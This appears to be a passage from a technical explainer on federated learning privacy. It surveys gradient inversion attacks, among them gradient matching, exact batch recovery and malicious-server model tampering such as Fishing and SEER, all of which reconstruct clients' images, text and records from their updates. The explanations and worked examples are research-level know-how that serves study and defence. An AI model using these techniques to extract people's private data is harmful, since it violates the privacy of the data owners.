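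Ownership is difficult because each client receives a complete copy of the model in every round. A company that leaves after round 50 still has the model trained up to that point. The others cannot remove its contribution by subtracting its old updates, because they computed their own later updates from models that already included it. A contract would have to settle in advance who may use or sell the model after leaving, and who pays if the shared policy breaks something.

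### What is a contribution worth?

FedAvg weights clients by their number of examples, but this is a poor guide to what each contribution is worth. Cherukuri and colleagues note that a large dataset may lack relevant situations. Their tests with missing clients show a further problem. In the BDD100K experiment, client 1 had about twice as much data as client 2, and together they held about three-quarters of the total:

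| Clients missing | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 61.5% |
| Client 1 | 58.6% |
| Client 2 | 59.1% |
| Clients 1 and 2 | 47.8% |

The first figure is YOLOv8's score with full participation, which assumes that the tests with missing clients also used YOLOv8.

Valuing clients 1 and 2 by how much accuracy falls when each is removed alone undervalues both, because each can largely replace the other. Accuracy falls by 2.9 points without client 1 and by 2.4 without client 2, which adds up to 5.3, but it falls by 13.7 points when both are removed.

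The Shapley value, from game theory, is the average amount a participant adds across every order in which the participants could join. If the other six clients are already present, client 1 adds 11.3 points when it joins before client 2 and 2.9 when it joins after, an average of 7.1. Client 2's average is 6.6. The two values add up to 13.7 and are nearly equal, although client 1 has twice the data.

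Calculating this for all eight clients would require up to 255 trained models, one for each combination of clients. For a robot policy, every model would also need trials on real arms. The companies would have to agree on the test tasks too, and each would prefer tasks that resemble its own.

### Benefiting without contributing

A client can also take the shared model without contributing anything. Suppose four companies have 50 demonstrations each, and a fifth has none but reports 200 and returns the model unchanged in every round. FedAvg gives the fifth company half the weight, so the shared model moves half as far as it should. If the company reports 10 demonstrations instead, it slows the others by about 5%, and they may never notice.

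The server could look for updates that contain no change, but the company could disguise them by adding small random numbers. Testing whether each update improves the model would be more reliable, although the server would need to see individual updates, which some privacy protections hide.

A company can also train honestly on routine tasks and keep its most valuable recordings out of the federation. No test of its updates would reveal this. Companies with a lot of data are the most tempted to do this because they gain the least from the others.

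Sharing only part of the policy might discourage free riders, since a company with no demonstrations of its own could not use the server's incomplete model directly. But a company with a few demonstrations might be able to train the missing part itself, and would then benefit from everyone else's data with little effort.

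## How can a gradient reveal the data it was computed from?

A client computes its update from its recordings, so anyone who receives the update can try to work backwards to them. In the earlier gripper example, with *w* at 0.2, an object 10 cm away and an operator's movement of 3 cm gave a gradient of −20. But an object 5 cm away would have given the same gradient for the same movement, so a recipient could not work out the distance from this number alone.

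An attacker can use a second gradient to tell which distance is correct. Most layers of a neural network also have a bias, a number that the layer adds to its output. If the gripper policy had a bias, currently at zero, the bias's gradient would be −2 with the object at 10 cm and −4 with the object at 5 cm. Dividing the weight's gradient, −20, by the bias's gradient gives the distance, since −20 divided by −2 is 10 and −20 divided by −4 is 5. The attacker can then work out the operator's movement from the distance and so recover the whole recording.

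### Dividing one gradient by another

The same division works for a fully connected layer, *y* = *Wx* + *b*. Each neuron in the layer computes one output from all the inputs, using its own row of weights *w* and its own bias. Let δ be the rate at which the loss changes with the neuron's output. Raising the bias raises the output by the same amount, so the bias gradient is δ. Raising the first weight raises the output *x*₁ times as much, so the gradient for that weight is δ*x*₁. The same holds for the other weights, so the neuron's full weight gradient is δ*x*, and dividing it by the bias gradient δ gives the input *x*.

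For example, suppose a neuron receives *x* = (0.2, 0.7, 0.5) and δ is −0.4. The client sends a gradient of (−0.08, −0.28, −0.20) for the weights and −0.4 for the bias. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives exactly (0.2, 0.7, 0.5).

The server doesn't need to know the loss, the label or the rest of the network. *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) generalised a 2017 result by Phong and colleagues, proving that the server can calculate the input to any fully connected layer this way, as long as δ is nonzero for at least one neuron. In a network made only of fully connected layers, an attacker can recover the original input. Image networks usually start with other kinds of layers, so the division returns only the processed features that reach the fully connected layer.

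Clients normally compute a gradient over a batch of examples, in which case dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives a mixture of their inputs. Suppose the same neuron also receives (0.6, 0.1, 0.9), with a δ of −0.1. The two weight gradients add up to (−0.14, −0.29, −0.29) and the two bias gradients to −0.5, so the division gives (0.28, 0.58, 0.58). This is 80% of the first input plus 20% of the second, because the first input's δ was four times as large. Averaging the gradients instead of adding them gives the same result.

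The mixture may not look like either input. If the second δ were +0.3, the division would give (−1.0, 2.5, −0.7), which is four times the first input minus three times the second.

Many networks apply ReLU, a function that replaces negative outputs with zero, after each layer. An example that gives a neuron a negative output adds nothing to that neuron's gradient. If only one example in a batch gives the neuron a positive output, the division returns that example exactly, however large the batch. In ordinary training this happens by chance, but a malicious server can arrange it by altering the model.

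### Reading labels from the last layer

In image classification, the last layer's gradient often reveals what each picture shows before an attacker reconstructs any pixels. A classifier gives each class a score, converts the scores into probabilities and is usually trained with cross-entropy loss. The gradient for each score is then the predicted probability, with 1 subtracted for the true class. If a picture shows a mug and the model gives probabilities of 0.2 for mug, 0.5 for bowl and 0.3 for plate, the three gradients are −0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. Only the gradient for mug, the true class, is negative.

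Clients send gradients for the last layer's weights rather than for the scores. Each weight gradient is a score's gradient multiplied by one of the layer's inputs. After a ReLU those inputs are never negative, so the multiplication never flips the sign. Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020) used these signs in *iDLG* to recover every label in tests on three datasets. The method works at any stage of training, but it needs a separate gradient for each picture.

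In a batch, positive values from one picture can hide the negative value from another. Suppose the last layer has two inputs. The mug picture activates only the first and a picture of a plate activates only the second, both with a strength of 1. For the plate picture, the model gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The combined weight gradients are:

| Class | First input | Second input | Total |
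|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | −0.8 | 0.1 | −0.7 |
| Bowl | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Plate | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

The totals reveal only the mug, but the smallest entry is negative in both the mug's row and the plate's row. In *See through Gradients*, Yin, Mallya and colleagues (2021) therefore ranked the classes by the smallest entry in each row. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, this identified 99.5% of the labels in batches of 8 and 98.1% in batches of 96, compared with 96.1% and 82.1% using the totals. The method assumes that no class appears twice in a batch, which is reasonable with 1,000 classes but not with ten.

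### Guessing until the gradients match

When simple division isn't enough, an attacker can search for the input by trial and error. This is called gradient matching, and it works in four steps:

1. Start with a guess *x*′, usually random noise.
2. Run the guess through the shared model and compute its gradient, as the client did with the real data.
3. Measure the distance between this gradient and the client's gradient *g*.
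4. Change the guess slightly to reduce the distance, and return to step 2.

An honest-but-curious server can do all this because it has the model. The procedure is ordinary training turned around, with the parameters fixed and the data changing. With a known label *y*, the attacker looks for the *x*′ that minimises

*D*(∇*L*(*x*′, *y*), *g*) + λ*R*(*x*′).

*D* is the distance between the two gradients. *R* is a prior that penalizes guesses that do not look like real data, and λ sets the strength of this penalty.

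The gripper example shows why a prior can be necessary. Suppose there is no bias, and the attacker knows that the operator moved 3 cm. If the attacker first guesses that the object is 9 cm away, the gradient is −21.6, and raising the guess to 10 cm gives the −20 that the client sent. But an attacker who starts at 4 cm gets −17.6 and will stop at 5 cm, where the gradient is also exactly −20, so the attacker cannot tell from the gradient alone which distance is right. A prior that penalises distances outside the usual range, say 8 to 12 cm, would rule out the wrong one.

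A common prior for images is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. It's low for most photographs, because they contain large smooth areas, and high for noise.

### From thumbnails to photographs

*Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) introduced gradient matching with the squared difference as the distance and no prior. The attack recovered small pictures of digits, objects and faces almost perfectly. Starting from random words, it also reproduced most of three sentences from the gradients of the language model BERT within 30 steps.

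The test conditions made the attack much easier. The networks had random parameters, as they would before training, and Zhu and colleagues replaced ReLU with a smoother function and removed the steps that shrink the image inside the network. The attack worked on batches of up to eight images and on images of up to 64 by 64 pixels. It also had to guess the labels, and Zhao and colleagues found that it got only 79% to 90% of them right, even for single images.

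Geiping and colleagues made the attack work on trained networks. They replaced the squared difference with the cosine distance, which compares only the directions of the two gradients. They argued that a gradient's length mostly reflects how well the model already fits an example, while its direction carries more information about the example. They added total variation as a prior and used Adam to adjust the guess.

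They compared both approaches on 32-by-32-pixel images using peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures pixel accuracy in decibels. At 20 dB the typical error is 10% of the range from black to white, and at 40 dB it is 1%.

| | Small network, untrained | Small network, trained | Deeper network, untrained | Deeper network, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared difference (2019) | 46.3 dB | 13.2 dB | 10.3 dB | 6.9 dB |
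| Cosine distance (2020) | 18.0 dB | 18.1 dB | 19.8 dB | 14.0 dB |

The 2019 method was far better under its own conditions but failed almost completely on the trained deeper network. In a separate test on a trained network, Geiping and colleagues reached 20.1 dB with their full method and 15.1 dB with the squared difference. Removing total variation made almost no difference (20.0 dB), while returning to the 2019 optimiser lowered the result to 5.1 dB. Much of the progress therefore came from better optimisation rather than from added assumptions about images.

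Geiping and colleagues also reconstructed single ImageNet photographs from the gradients of a trained network with 152 layers. Two photographs of fish came out clearly, while the reconstruction of a black swan revealed almost nothing. Most reconstructions from a batch of 100 small images were unrecognisable, but a few still showed what the original contained.

Yin and colleagues' GradInversion method extended the attack to batches of 8 to 48 ImageNet photographs, each 224 by 224 pixels. It first recovered the labels, then matched gradients with two further aids.

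Yin and colleagues' attack used batch normalisation, a step in many image networks that rescales each layer's features using their mean and variance over the batch. They assumed that clients send these statistics with the gradient, and searched for images that reproduced them. Reconstructions from batches of eight reached 12.9 dB with the exact statistics and 11.2 dB when the attacker had only the averages stored in the model. In *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?*, Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022) later called the published attacks impractical when clients update these statistics during training, but they also built an attack that worked under that condition.

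Running the search several times also helped. Different random starts produced different pictures, with the right kind of object in slightly different places. Yin and colleagues aligned and averaged these pictures, then penalised each search when its picture differed from the average.

The result of 12.9 dB corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 23%, so the reconstructions are recognisable but not exact. At a batch size of 48, about 28% of them were closer to their own original than to any other image in the dataset. That share nearly doubled for images with unusually large gradients. Networks that were better at extracting features also leaked more. A ResNet-50 with stronger pretraining gave 12.9 dB, an ordinary ResNet-50 gave 11.8 dB, and a smaller ResNet-18 gave 10.7 dB. Better pretraining may therefore help the attacker as well as the federation.

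### Letting a generative model narrow the search

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers, and almost all combinations of them look like noise. An attacker can confine the search to realistic pictures by using a generative model, a network *G* that turns a short list of numbers *z*, perhaps a few hundred, into an image. The attacker adjusts *z* instead of the pixels until the gradient computed from *G*(*z*) matches the client's.

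Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior*, showed that a generative model helps an attacker reconstruct training images, because the gradient alone is often insufficient. The model must be trained on similar data, such as faces if the clients are training on faces. If no such model is available, the server may be able to train one from the gradients it receives over many rounds.

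An attacker can also avoid the search by training a second network to predict data from gradients. For example, a server can take public images, compute their gradients with the shared model, and train the second network to predict the images from those gradients. *Learning To Invert* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) did this for images and text. *Gradient Inversion Transcript* (Chen and Liu, 2025) improved on it by giving the second network a structure that follows the shared model's gradient calculation in reverse. Training this network takes time, but it can then reconstruct data from the gradient alone, without the shared model's parameters. Gradient matching can also start from its output instead of random noise, which makes the search faster and the result better.

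Recent attacks use diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into images by removing a little noise at a time. One approach uses the client's gradient to steer each step. *GUIDE* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) reports that the researchers who proposed this approach in 2024 tested it only on updates from a single image.

Carletti and colleagues instead use a diffusion model to clean up the images that other attacks reconstruct. The server first runs an existing attack on gradients computed from public images. Since it has the originals, it can train the diffusion model on pairs of damaged and original images, about 106,000 of them in one experiment. The model learns to repair the damage that the attack causes. The server then runs the same attack on a client's update and passes the reconstructed images through the model.

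In the first experiment, the underlying attack separated the mixed features in a fully connected layer, much as software can separate voices in a recording, and then searched for images with those features. Carletti and colleagues measured the results with DreamSim, which estimates how different two pictures look to people. For batches of 256 ImageNet photographs, cleaning reduced the difference from 0.60 to 0.44. A cleaned picture after 4,000 steps also scored better than an uncleaned one after 25,000.

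The improvement was larger for faces. With updates from 16 images, the difference fell from 0.56 to 0.30, and Carletti and colleagues think some people might be recognisable. When the clients' faces came from a different collection than the attacker's training images, the difference still fell from 0.54 to 0.37.

These gains depend partly on the measure used. On the ImageNet photographs, the cleaned pictures scored worse than the attack's original reconstructions on LPIPS, an older measure of visual similarity (0.54 against 0.48 for the largest batches, where lower is better). Carletti and colleagues argue from visual comparisons that DreamSim is the better guide. The method also brought no real improvement when the original reconstructions were unrecognisable.

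### Why a convincing picture can be wrong

When a gradient does not determine every detail of an image, a generative model fills in the rest with details that are common in its training data. If an update shows only that a kitchen contains a table, the model may add a typical window and chairs. The picture looks more convincing than a blurred one, but the added window and chairs are not evidence of what the client's home contains.

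In a comparison by Yin and colleagues, an attack that searched with a generative model reached 10.1 dB, while the random noise from which their own searches started was at 10.0 dB. The attack's pictures looked much more realistic than noise, but pixel by pixel they were hardly closer to the originals. In their survey *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) similarly rate attacks that search over *z* as high in visual quality but able to recover only the general content. They describe direct gradient matching as aiming at the original image but producing poorer pictures.

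The shared model can also introduce errors into a reconstruction. Geiping and colleagues noticed that images reconstructed from trained networks looked more like typical members of their class than the originals did. One reconstructed owl had larger eyes than the original. Some objects also moved or appeared twice.

A reconstruction that matches the gradient can still contain such errors, because different inputs can produce the same gradient, as in the gripper example. GUIDE's final result is the cleaned picture, and the published procedure does not test whether that picture still matches the client's update.

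A reconstructed image can do harm even if some of its details are wrong. For example, it may reveal that a home contains a child's bed, which is private, but show the bed in the wrong colour. An attacker who wants a particular face, document or floor plan, however, needs to know which details are real.

### Exact recovery from a batch

For some networks, an attacker can recover the individual inputs in a batch exactly from its gradient, without a prior on the data. *SPEAR* (Dimitrov, Baader and colleagues, 2024) was the first to do this for whole batches with an honest-but-curious server.

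The method relies on the fact that, for a batch of *b* images, a fully connected layer's weight gradient is the product of two matrices, Δ*X*. Δ contains one δ for each neuron and image, and *X* contains the images. The server receives only the product. It can split this into two factors *L* and *R*, but, as with LoRA adapters, infinitely many pairs of factors have the same product.

ReLU provides the missing clue. Early in training, each neuron is inactive for about half the images, so about half the entries of Δ are zero. The attacker looks for factors with this pattern:

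1. Pick *b* − 1 neurons at random.
2. Find the combination of *L*'s columns that is zero for all of them.
3. Check the other neurons. If about half of their entries are zero as well, the combination is probably one image's column of Δ. If few are, discard it and pick again.

The third step succeeds when one image leaves all the chosen neurons inactive. Once the attacker has a column for every image, the bias gradient gives the correct scale, and the attacker can recover the images. The attacker can then compute the gradient of the reconstructed batch and check that it matches the client's.

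Dimitrov and colleagues recovered batches of up to about 25 ImageNet images exactly, in around a minute each. Larger batches quickly become impractical because the chance of picking suitable neurons for a batch of *b* images is roughly *b*/2^(*b*−1), or about 1 in 50 for ten images, 1 in 670,000 for 25, and 1 in 6 × 10²⁷ for 100.

In *SPEAR++*, Bakarsky, Dimitrov and colleagues (2025) replaced the random picks with a directed search that adjusts a combination of columns step by step to bring as many entries as possible close to zero. They tested it on 100 batches of small images for each setting and counted a batch as recovered if the average accuracy was above 90 dB, a typical error of about 0.003%.

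| Neurons in the layer | Images in the batch | Batches recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 95% |
| 200 | 30 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 65 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 41% |
| 4,000 | 150 | 100% |
| 4,000 | 210 | 7% |

Wider layers leak more because each neuron adds information about the same images, but there is a sharp limit on the batch size the attack can recover. With 4,000 neurons, it recovered every batch of 150 images but few batches of 210.

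Both methods need a fully connected layer with ReLU, and they return the images themselves only if that layer comes first. Image networks often start with convolutional layers, which slide small filters across an image. Eltaras, Malluhi and colleagues (2025) addressed these layers in *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks*. They calculated the input to the first fully connected layer by division, then worked backwards one convolutional layer at a time, using the gradients of each layer's filters to form equations for its input. They extended the method from single small images to larger images and small batches.

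### Reconstructions that an attacker can verify

An attacker can often tell whether an attack has worked by looking at the reconstructed photograph. Reconstructed rows of numbers, such as census records or robot joint readings, are harder to judge because a mixture of two rows can look as plausible as a real one. Researchers usually measure success by comparing reconstructions with the original data, which a real attacker does not have.

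The check in *SPEAR* works only if the batch is no larger than the number of values in each input. Images easily meet this condition, but a reading of seven joint angles would limit the batch to seven. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier check for tabular data, which repeats a gradient-matching attack 10 to 30 times and accepts the values on which the runs agree most. This takes a lot of computation and doesn't prove that those values are correct.

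Diana and colleagues' attack can certify its results, but it requires a malicious server. The server gives every neuron in the first layer the same weights but a different bias, so they all calculate the same score for a record but each becomes active at a different score.

Suppose three records have scores of 1.2, 3.4 and 3.6, and four neurons become active at scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The first neuron responds to all three records and the second only to the last two. The server sets the later layers so that it can rescale the neurons' gradients to a common size. Subtracting the second gradient from the first then leaves only the contribution of the record at 1.2, and dividing the weight part by the bias part returns that record exactly. Subtracting the fourth gradient from the third leaves a mixture of the records at 3.4 and 3.6, so in the next round the server places another threshold at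 3.5 to separate them.

The server still has to find out which results are single records. In each round it also draws new random weights for the last layer, which changes how strongly each record contributes. A single record might change from 0.5*x*₁ to 0.7*x*₁, which keeps its direction, while a mixture might change from 0.5*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂ to 0.7*x*₁ + 0.3*x*₂, which does not. If a result keeps its direction in successive rounds, the server can confirm that it has isolated a record and stop searching in that range of scores.

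In one test, a client used 2,048 income records as a single batch. The attack recovered all 2,048 within 11 rounds and verified them by round 12, with no false results. It also recovered the value the model was learning to predict for each record. The best previous attack of this kind needed 20 rounds, even with a setting chosen using knowledge of the client's data. After four rounds, the earlier attack had recovered nearly 1,000 correct records and about 430 false ones, and the attacker could not have told which were correct.

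## How much can a server recover under realistic training conditions?

An honest-but-curious server can often recover recognisable pictures from a single gradient computed on a few images. If a client trains for several steps on many images before sending an update, the attacks tested so far recover little. Text used to train language models is easier to recover. A malicious server can undo much of the protection that large batches give, though clients may notice.

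Researchers disagree about how serious this threat is. Guo and colleagues conclude that honest servers pose a limited threat. Wang and Li argue in *Hear No Evil* (2025) that malicious servers do not seriously threaten practical systems either. But *TIGER* (2026) warns that failed attacks on language models may understate the risk, because those attacks rely on computationally intensive searches, strong assumptions about language, or checks that small numerical errors can disrupt. Two papers from November 2026 also report stronger attacks, one on LoRA adapters and one on text.

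### Six attacks under the same conditions

Guo and colleagues compared Geiping and colleagues' gradient matching with three attacks that use generative models and two that need a malicious server. They used 64 images from each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (32 by 32 pixels, in 10 and 100 classes), ImageNet (224 by 224 pixels) and CelebA (celebrity faces). The client's model was usually ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network. They scored the reconstructions on pixel accuracy, in decibels, and on two measures of visual similarity.

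They also derived a limit on the error of gradient matching. After *I* search steps, the distance between the reconstructed batch *x̂* and the original *x*\* is at most

(1 − μ/(μ + *L*))ᴵ ‖*x̂*₀ − *x*\*‖ + κ√(2*BCHW*(μ + *L*))/μ.

Here, *x̂*₀ is the first guess, *B* is the number of images, *C* is the number of colour channels, and *H* and *W* are the height and width. μ and *L* describe how sharply the attacker's objective curves, and κ describes how much its slope varies between the models of different rounds. The first term shrinks towards zero as the search continues. Further searching does not reduce the second term, which grows with the square root of the number of pixel values in the batch. It becomes 8 times larger when the batch goes from one image to 64, and 7 times larger when the images go from 32 to 224 pixels a side.

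The bound assumes that the objective has a single lowest point, but in the gripper example two distances matched the gradient equally well. The bound also doesn't show that individual pictures get worse in larger batches, although the experiments do. The total error in the bound grows with the square root of the number of values, but it would do so even if the error per value stayed constant. If every value is off by 0.1, the total error is 1 for 100 values and 10 for 10,000.

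Larger images, deeper networks and trained models also made the reconstructions worse. A single image was harder to recover from the 50-layer ResNet-50 than a batch of 64 from ResNet-18. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the attack's search getting stuck more easily. But Yin and colleagues recovered more from ResNet-50 than from ResNet-18 using a different attack, so depth isn't reliable protection for a client. Trained models leak less to gradient matching because different images produce more similar gradients.

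Repeated labels also make images harder to recover. The attack reached 22.0 dB (a typical pixel error of 8%) on four CIFAR-10 images of different classes, but only 14.0 dB (an error of 20%) on four images of the same class. When the images shared a class, each image's gradient pointed in almost the same direction as the gradient of the whole batch, so the attacker had little information for telling them apart.

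### What several local steps hide

In FedAvg the server sees only the total change after all the local steps. An attacker can still try to match it by starting from guessed images, running the client's whole local training on them, and adjusting the images until the simulated change resembles the real one. This works best if the attacker knows the client's learning rate, batch size and number of passes over the data. Guo and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-100:

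| Local training | Settings known | Settings guessed | Update treated as one gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pass, batches of 1 | 12.0 dB | 12.3 dB | 11.4 dB |
| 1 pass, batches of 16 | 14.5 dB | 12.3 dB | 11.6 dB |
| 5 passes, batches of 1 | 11.5 dB | 10.9 dB | 11.5 dB |
| 5 passes, batches of 16 | 14.9 dB | 12.2 dB | 11.0 dB |

For comparison, a uniform grey image would score roughly 12 dB, since pixel values in these images typically differ from their average by about a quarter of the full range. Attackers clearly beat that score only when they knew the training settings and the client used larger batches, and so took fewer steps. Five training passes gave hardly more protection than one. Servers often prescribe the training settings, so it is realistic to assume that the attacker knows them.

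Guo and colleagues conclude that gradient matching is the most practical attack because it needs only the model and the update, but that its results are poor and FedAvg itself resists it. They advise clients to use large batches and several local steps. Their evidence for this comes from one version of gradient matching, published in 2020, so it shows the limits of that attack but doesn't rule out better ones.

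The attacks with generative models did not change the researchers' view. One searched for the input to a fixed image generator. When the researchers replaced the client's gradient with random noise, the attack still produced equally plausible pictures as long as it knew the label, so the pictures came almost entirely from the generator and the label. Another attack worked only on networks with the sigmoid activation function, which few current models use. Wu and colleagues' trained inversion network needed a dataset similar to the client's.

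### LoRA adapters still leak

A LoRA adapter exposes far fewer numbers than a full update, which might protect the client. Guo and colleagues tested this on vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and process them together. Their attack recovered small images fairly well and ImageNet photographs poorly. Smaller pretrained models leaked less, perhaps because their adapters have fewer parameters.

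In *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026) found one reason such attacks fail. A vision transformer marks the location of each image patch with numbers called positional embeddings. LoRA normally leaves these frozen, so the update contains little information about where each patch belongs, and the attacker may recover the right patches but put them in the wrong places.

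Their server therefore has clients train a slightly modified model, with trainable positional embeddings in every layer. The clients' updates then include gradients for these embeddings, which help the attacker put the patches in order. The attacker also uses a generative model to search for the image instead of adjusting pixels directly. For a single CIFAR-10 image and one local step, the extra embeddings raised reconstruction accuracy from 15.8 to 25.9 dB, cutting the typical pixel error from 16% to 5%. They helped about as much with small adapters, adding 10.7 dB at a LoRA rank of 16.

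Accuracy fell quickly as the client put more images into its one training step:

| Images in the batch | CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 pixels | CelebA faces, 64 × 64 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.9 dB | 22.4 dB |
| 4 | 21.0 dB | 17.3 dB |
| 16 | 13.7 dB | 12.8 dB |
| 32 | 11.8 dB | 11.9 dB |

Larger images were harder to reconstruct, but with one image per update, the attack still reached 19.5 dB on 128-by-128-pixel faces. Badiya and colleagues report that individual people were identifiable.

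The attack did much worse when clients took several local steps. With 16 CIFAR-10 images per client and two, four or eight steps, it reached only 13.1 to 13.6 dB. Two older attacks without the extra embeddings scored between 13.3 and 14.1 dB under the same conditions, though the new attack's reconstructed images did better on a measure of visual similarity.

A single step on 16 images gave 13.7 dB, about the same as eight steps on 16 images, so most of the protection seems to come from mixing many images rather than from the extra steps. A client that takes many steps on only one or two images may be less safe than the general finding about FedAvg suggests.

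The attacker also had several advantages. It knew the labels, its generator was trained on similar images, and both LoRA factors started from random values. When the images matched less closely, with car photographs from a different collection, it still reached 20.8 dB on single images of 64 by 64 pixels. When *B* started at zero, as is usual, the first gradient for *A* was also zero, and accuracy was 23.5 dB.

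The choice of pretrained model mattered more. A transformer pretrained on ImageNet gave 25.9 dB, compared with 17.7 dB for one pretrained on the small CIFAR images. This fits Yin and colleagues' finding that better pretraining helps the attacker. It is also compatible with Guo and colleagues' result, because a model can have good general features and still produce varied gradients on a task it has not yet learned.

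Badiya and colleagues call their server honest but curious because it announces the architecture before training and then follows the protocol. They point out that the extra embeddings slightly improve accuracy, from 97.7% to 97.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 84.4% to 85.0% on cars. But a server that chooses a design because it leaks more is close to a malicious one. Clients would find that motive hard to detect, because the design also has a legitimate purpose.

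### Text recovered by another client

In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026), the attacker is an ordinary client that follows the protocol. It can subtract the shared model after a round from the one before and divide by the learning rate to get the average gradient, then remove its own contribution. For example, if three clients have gradients of 2, 5 and 8, the average is 5. The client with 2 can calculate (3 × 5 − 2)/2 = 6.5, the average of the other two.

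The attack then works in four steps:

1. Find the tokens. A language model stores a row of numbers for every token in its vocabulary, and in many models only the rows of tokens that appeared in the training text have a nonzero gradient.
2. Build candidate sentences from these tokens, preferring continuations that fit the gradient of the output layer and that the model itself finds likely.
3. Calculate the gradient that each candidate would have caused, and accept the candidate if this gradient appears in the average with the same strength for several of its tokens.
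4. Subtract the gradients of the accepted sentences and start again with what is left.

In one test, the fourth step nearly doubled the number of sentences recovered. Four other clients each computed one gradient on 32 film-review sentences of up to 16 tokens, using a model with 160 million parameters. The first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences, and seven more passes brought the total to 100, or 78%, with no false ones. The best result for averages over so many sentences was 80.2%. The attack also recovered names, phone numbers and a home address word for word from a collection of company emails.

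Text suits this kind of attack because an attacker can test guesses exactly. Unlike a pixel, a token can't be slightly wrong, and a sentence with a wrong token produces a different gradient. *DAGER* used this property in 2024 for the first exact recovery of whole batches of text by a server. Its method stops working once the number of tokens in the batch reaches about the number of values the model uses to represent each token, which was 768 in the test above. The new attack succeeded with 2,048 tokens.

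Shrikanth and colleagues report that *DAGER* and two other earlier attacks recovered no sentence exactly in any of their tests. Exact recovery is a strict measure for *DAGER*, which cannot recover the last token of a sentence when the model is trained to predict the next token, so a sentence missing only that token counts as a failure.

The new attack also recovers less as the average covers more text. It recovered 41% to 43% of 512 short sentences, and the share approached zero with still more text. Longer sentences reduced recovery as well. The attack recovered all of 32 emails when they were up to 48 tokens long but far fewer at 96 tokens, where a third of the sentences it accepted were wrong.

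The full attack only works on models that run two parts of each layer in parallel, such as Pythia and GPT-J. Most language models run these parts one after the other. On GPT-2, a reduced version of the attack succeeded in nine settings and failed in three. It accepted 57 sentences across these settings, and 38 of them were exactly right. On the larger Mistral-7B, it recovered 7 of 32 sentences. All these tests used full fine-tuning. Training with a LoRA adapter normally leaves the table of tokens frozen, which would remove the attack's starting point.

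The claim that text can be recovered from FedAvg updates needs some qualification. In the scheme that Shrikanth and colleagues analyse, every client sends a gradient computed at the shared parameters, which is closer to FedSGD than to FedAvg. They report that recovery stayed the same across 20 combinations of local step counts and learning rates. That is plausible if the local steps barely move the model, because the update is then almost a sum of gradients computed at the starting point. Text is harder to recover from an update produced by hundreds of larger steps.

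When the server used FedAdam, the attack recovered nothing, because the first change to the shared model reveals little more than the sign of each gradient entry. Shrikanth and colleagues caution that an attack designed for FedAdam might still succeed. FedAdam also hides nothing from the server itself, which receives the updates before applying FedAdam to them.

### How a malicious server singles out one example

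A server that changes the model can make each example in a large batch affect different parameters, or make one example dominate the whole gradient. It then doesn't have to separate the examples' contributions afterwards.

Robbing the Fed, an attack from 2022, inserts a fully connected layer at the start of the network. The layer works like the one in Diana and colleagues' attack on tabular data, with thresholds for a property such as brightness. The server recovers an image exactly if no other image falls between the same two neighbouring thresholds.

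With 1,000 equally likely intervals and 64 images, each image has a 0.999⁶³, or about 94%, chance of having an interval to itself, which averages about 60 of the 64 images. Guo and colleagues recovered 60 or 61 of 64 on the three collections they tested, whether the images were small or large. The attack requires a much bigger model, because 1,000 such neurons need about 150 million weights for colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. A variant of the attack also works when clients take several local steps.

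LOKI (2024) inserts a convolutional layer and two fully connected layers, and gives each client different convolutional filters. Each client's images then affect a separate group of weights, so the server can tell the clients apart even if it sees only the sum of their updates.

Fishing, from 2022, changes the model's weights but not its architecture. The server makes the model very unsure about one class and confident about the rest. Suppose a batch has one picture of a mug, which the model gives a 0.001 probability of being a mug, and 63 other pictures that it classifies correctly with a probability of 0.999. The gradient for the true class's score is −0.999 for the mug and −0.001 for each of the others. The mug accounts for 94% of the total, so the server can run ordinary gradient matching as if the mug were the only picture in the batch.

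In tests by Guo and colleagues, batch size did not affect the Fishing attack, but larger images and deeper networks made the final reconstruction worse. Unlike ordinary gradient matching, Fishing worked better on trained models than on untrained ones, possibly because trained models extract clearer features for the server to select by.

All these changes leave patterns that a client could look for. SEER, from 2024, is designed to avoid this by training the shared model together with a secret decoder, so that the altered weights look like the result of ordinary training. It extracts one image per batch, such as the darkest, from batches as large as 512.

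*The Gradient Puppeteer* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents EGGV, an attack that aims to recover every image in the batch. Before sending out the model, the server trains it jointly with a simple decoder on public images. The decoder has to reconstruct the images from only 0.4% of the gradient's entries, which forces the model to encode information about all the images in its gradients. The server then discards the decoder and runs ordinary gradient matching on the clients' updates.

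On batches of eight CIFAR-100 images, EGGV recovered all eight, with an accuracy of 20.4 to 22.9 dB. Fishing and SEER recovered only one image per batch, with accuracies of at most 12.9 and 16.0 dB respectively. The public images EGGV used did not have to resemble the client's. But eight small images and a single gradient are easy conditions for an attack, and Xiang and colleagues did not show that EGGV keeps its advantage when clients take many local training steps.

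### Can clients notice?

Inserted layers are the easiest change to catch. Wang and Li point out that a client often defines the model in its own software and receives only the weights. Common software either reports an error for weights that belong to an unknown layer or ignores them, so the attack fails without any special defence. This doesn't protect a client that accepts whatever architecture the server specifies.

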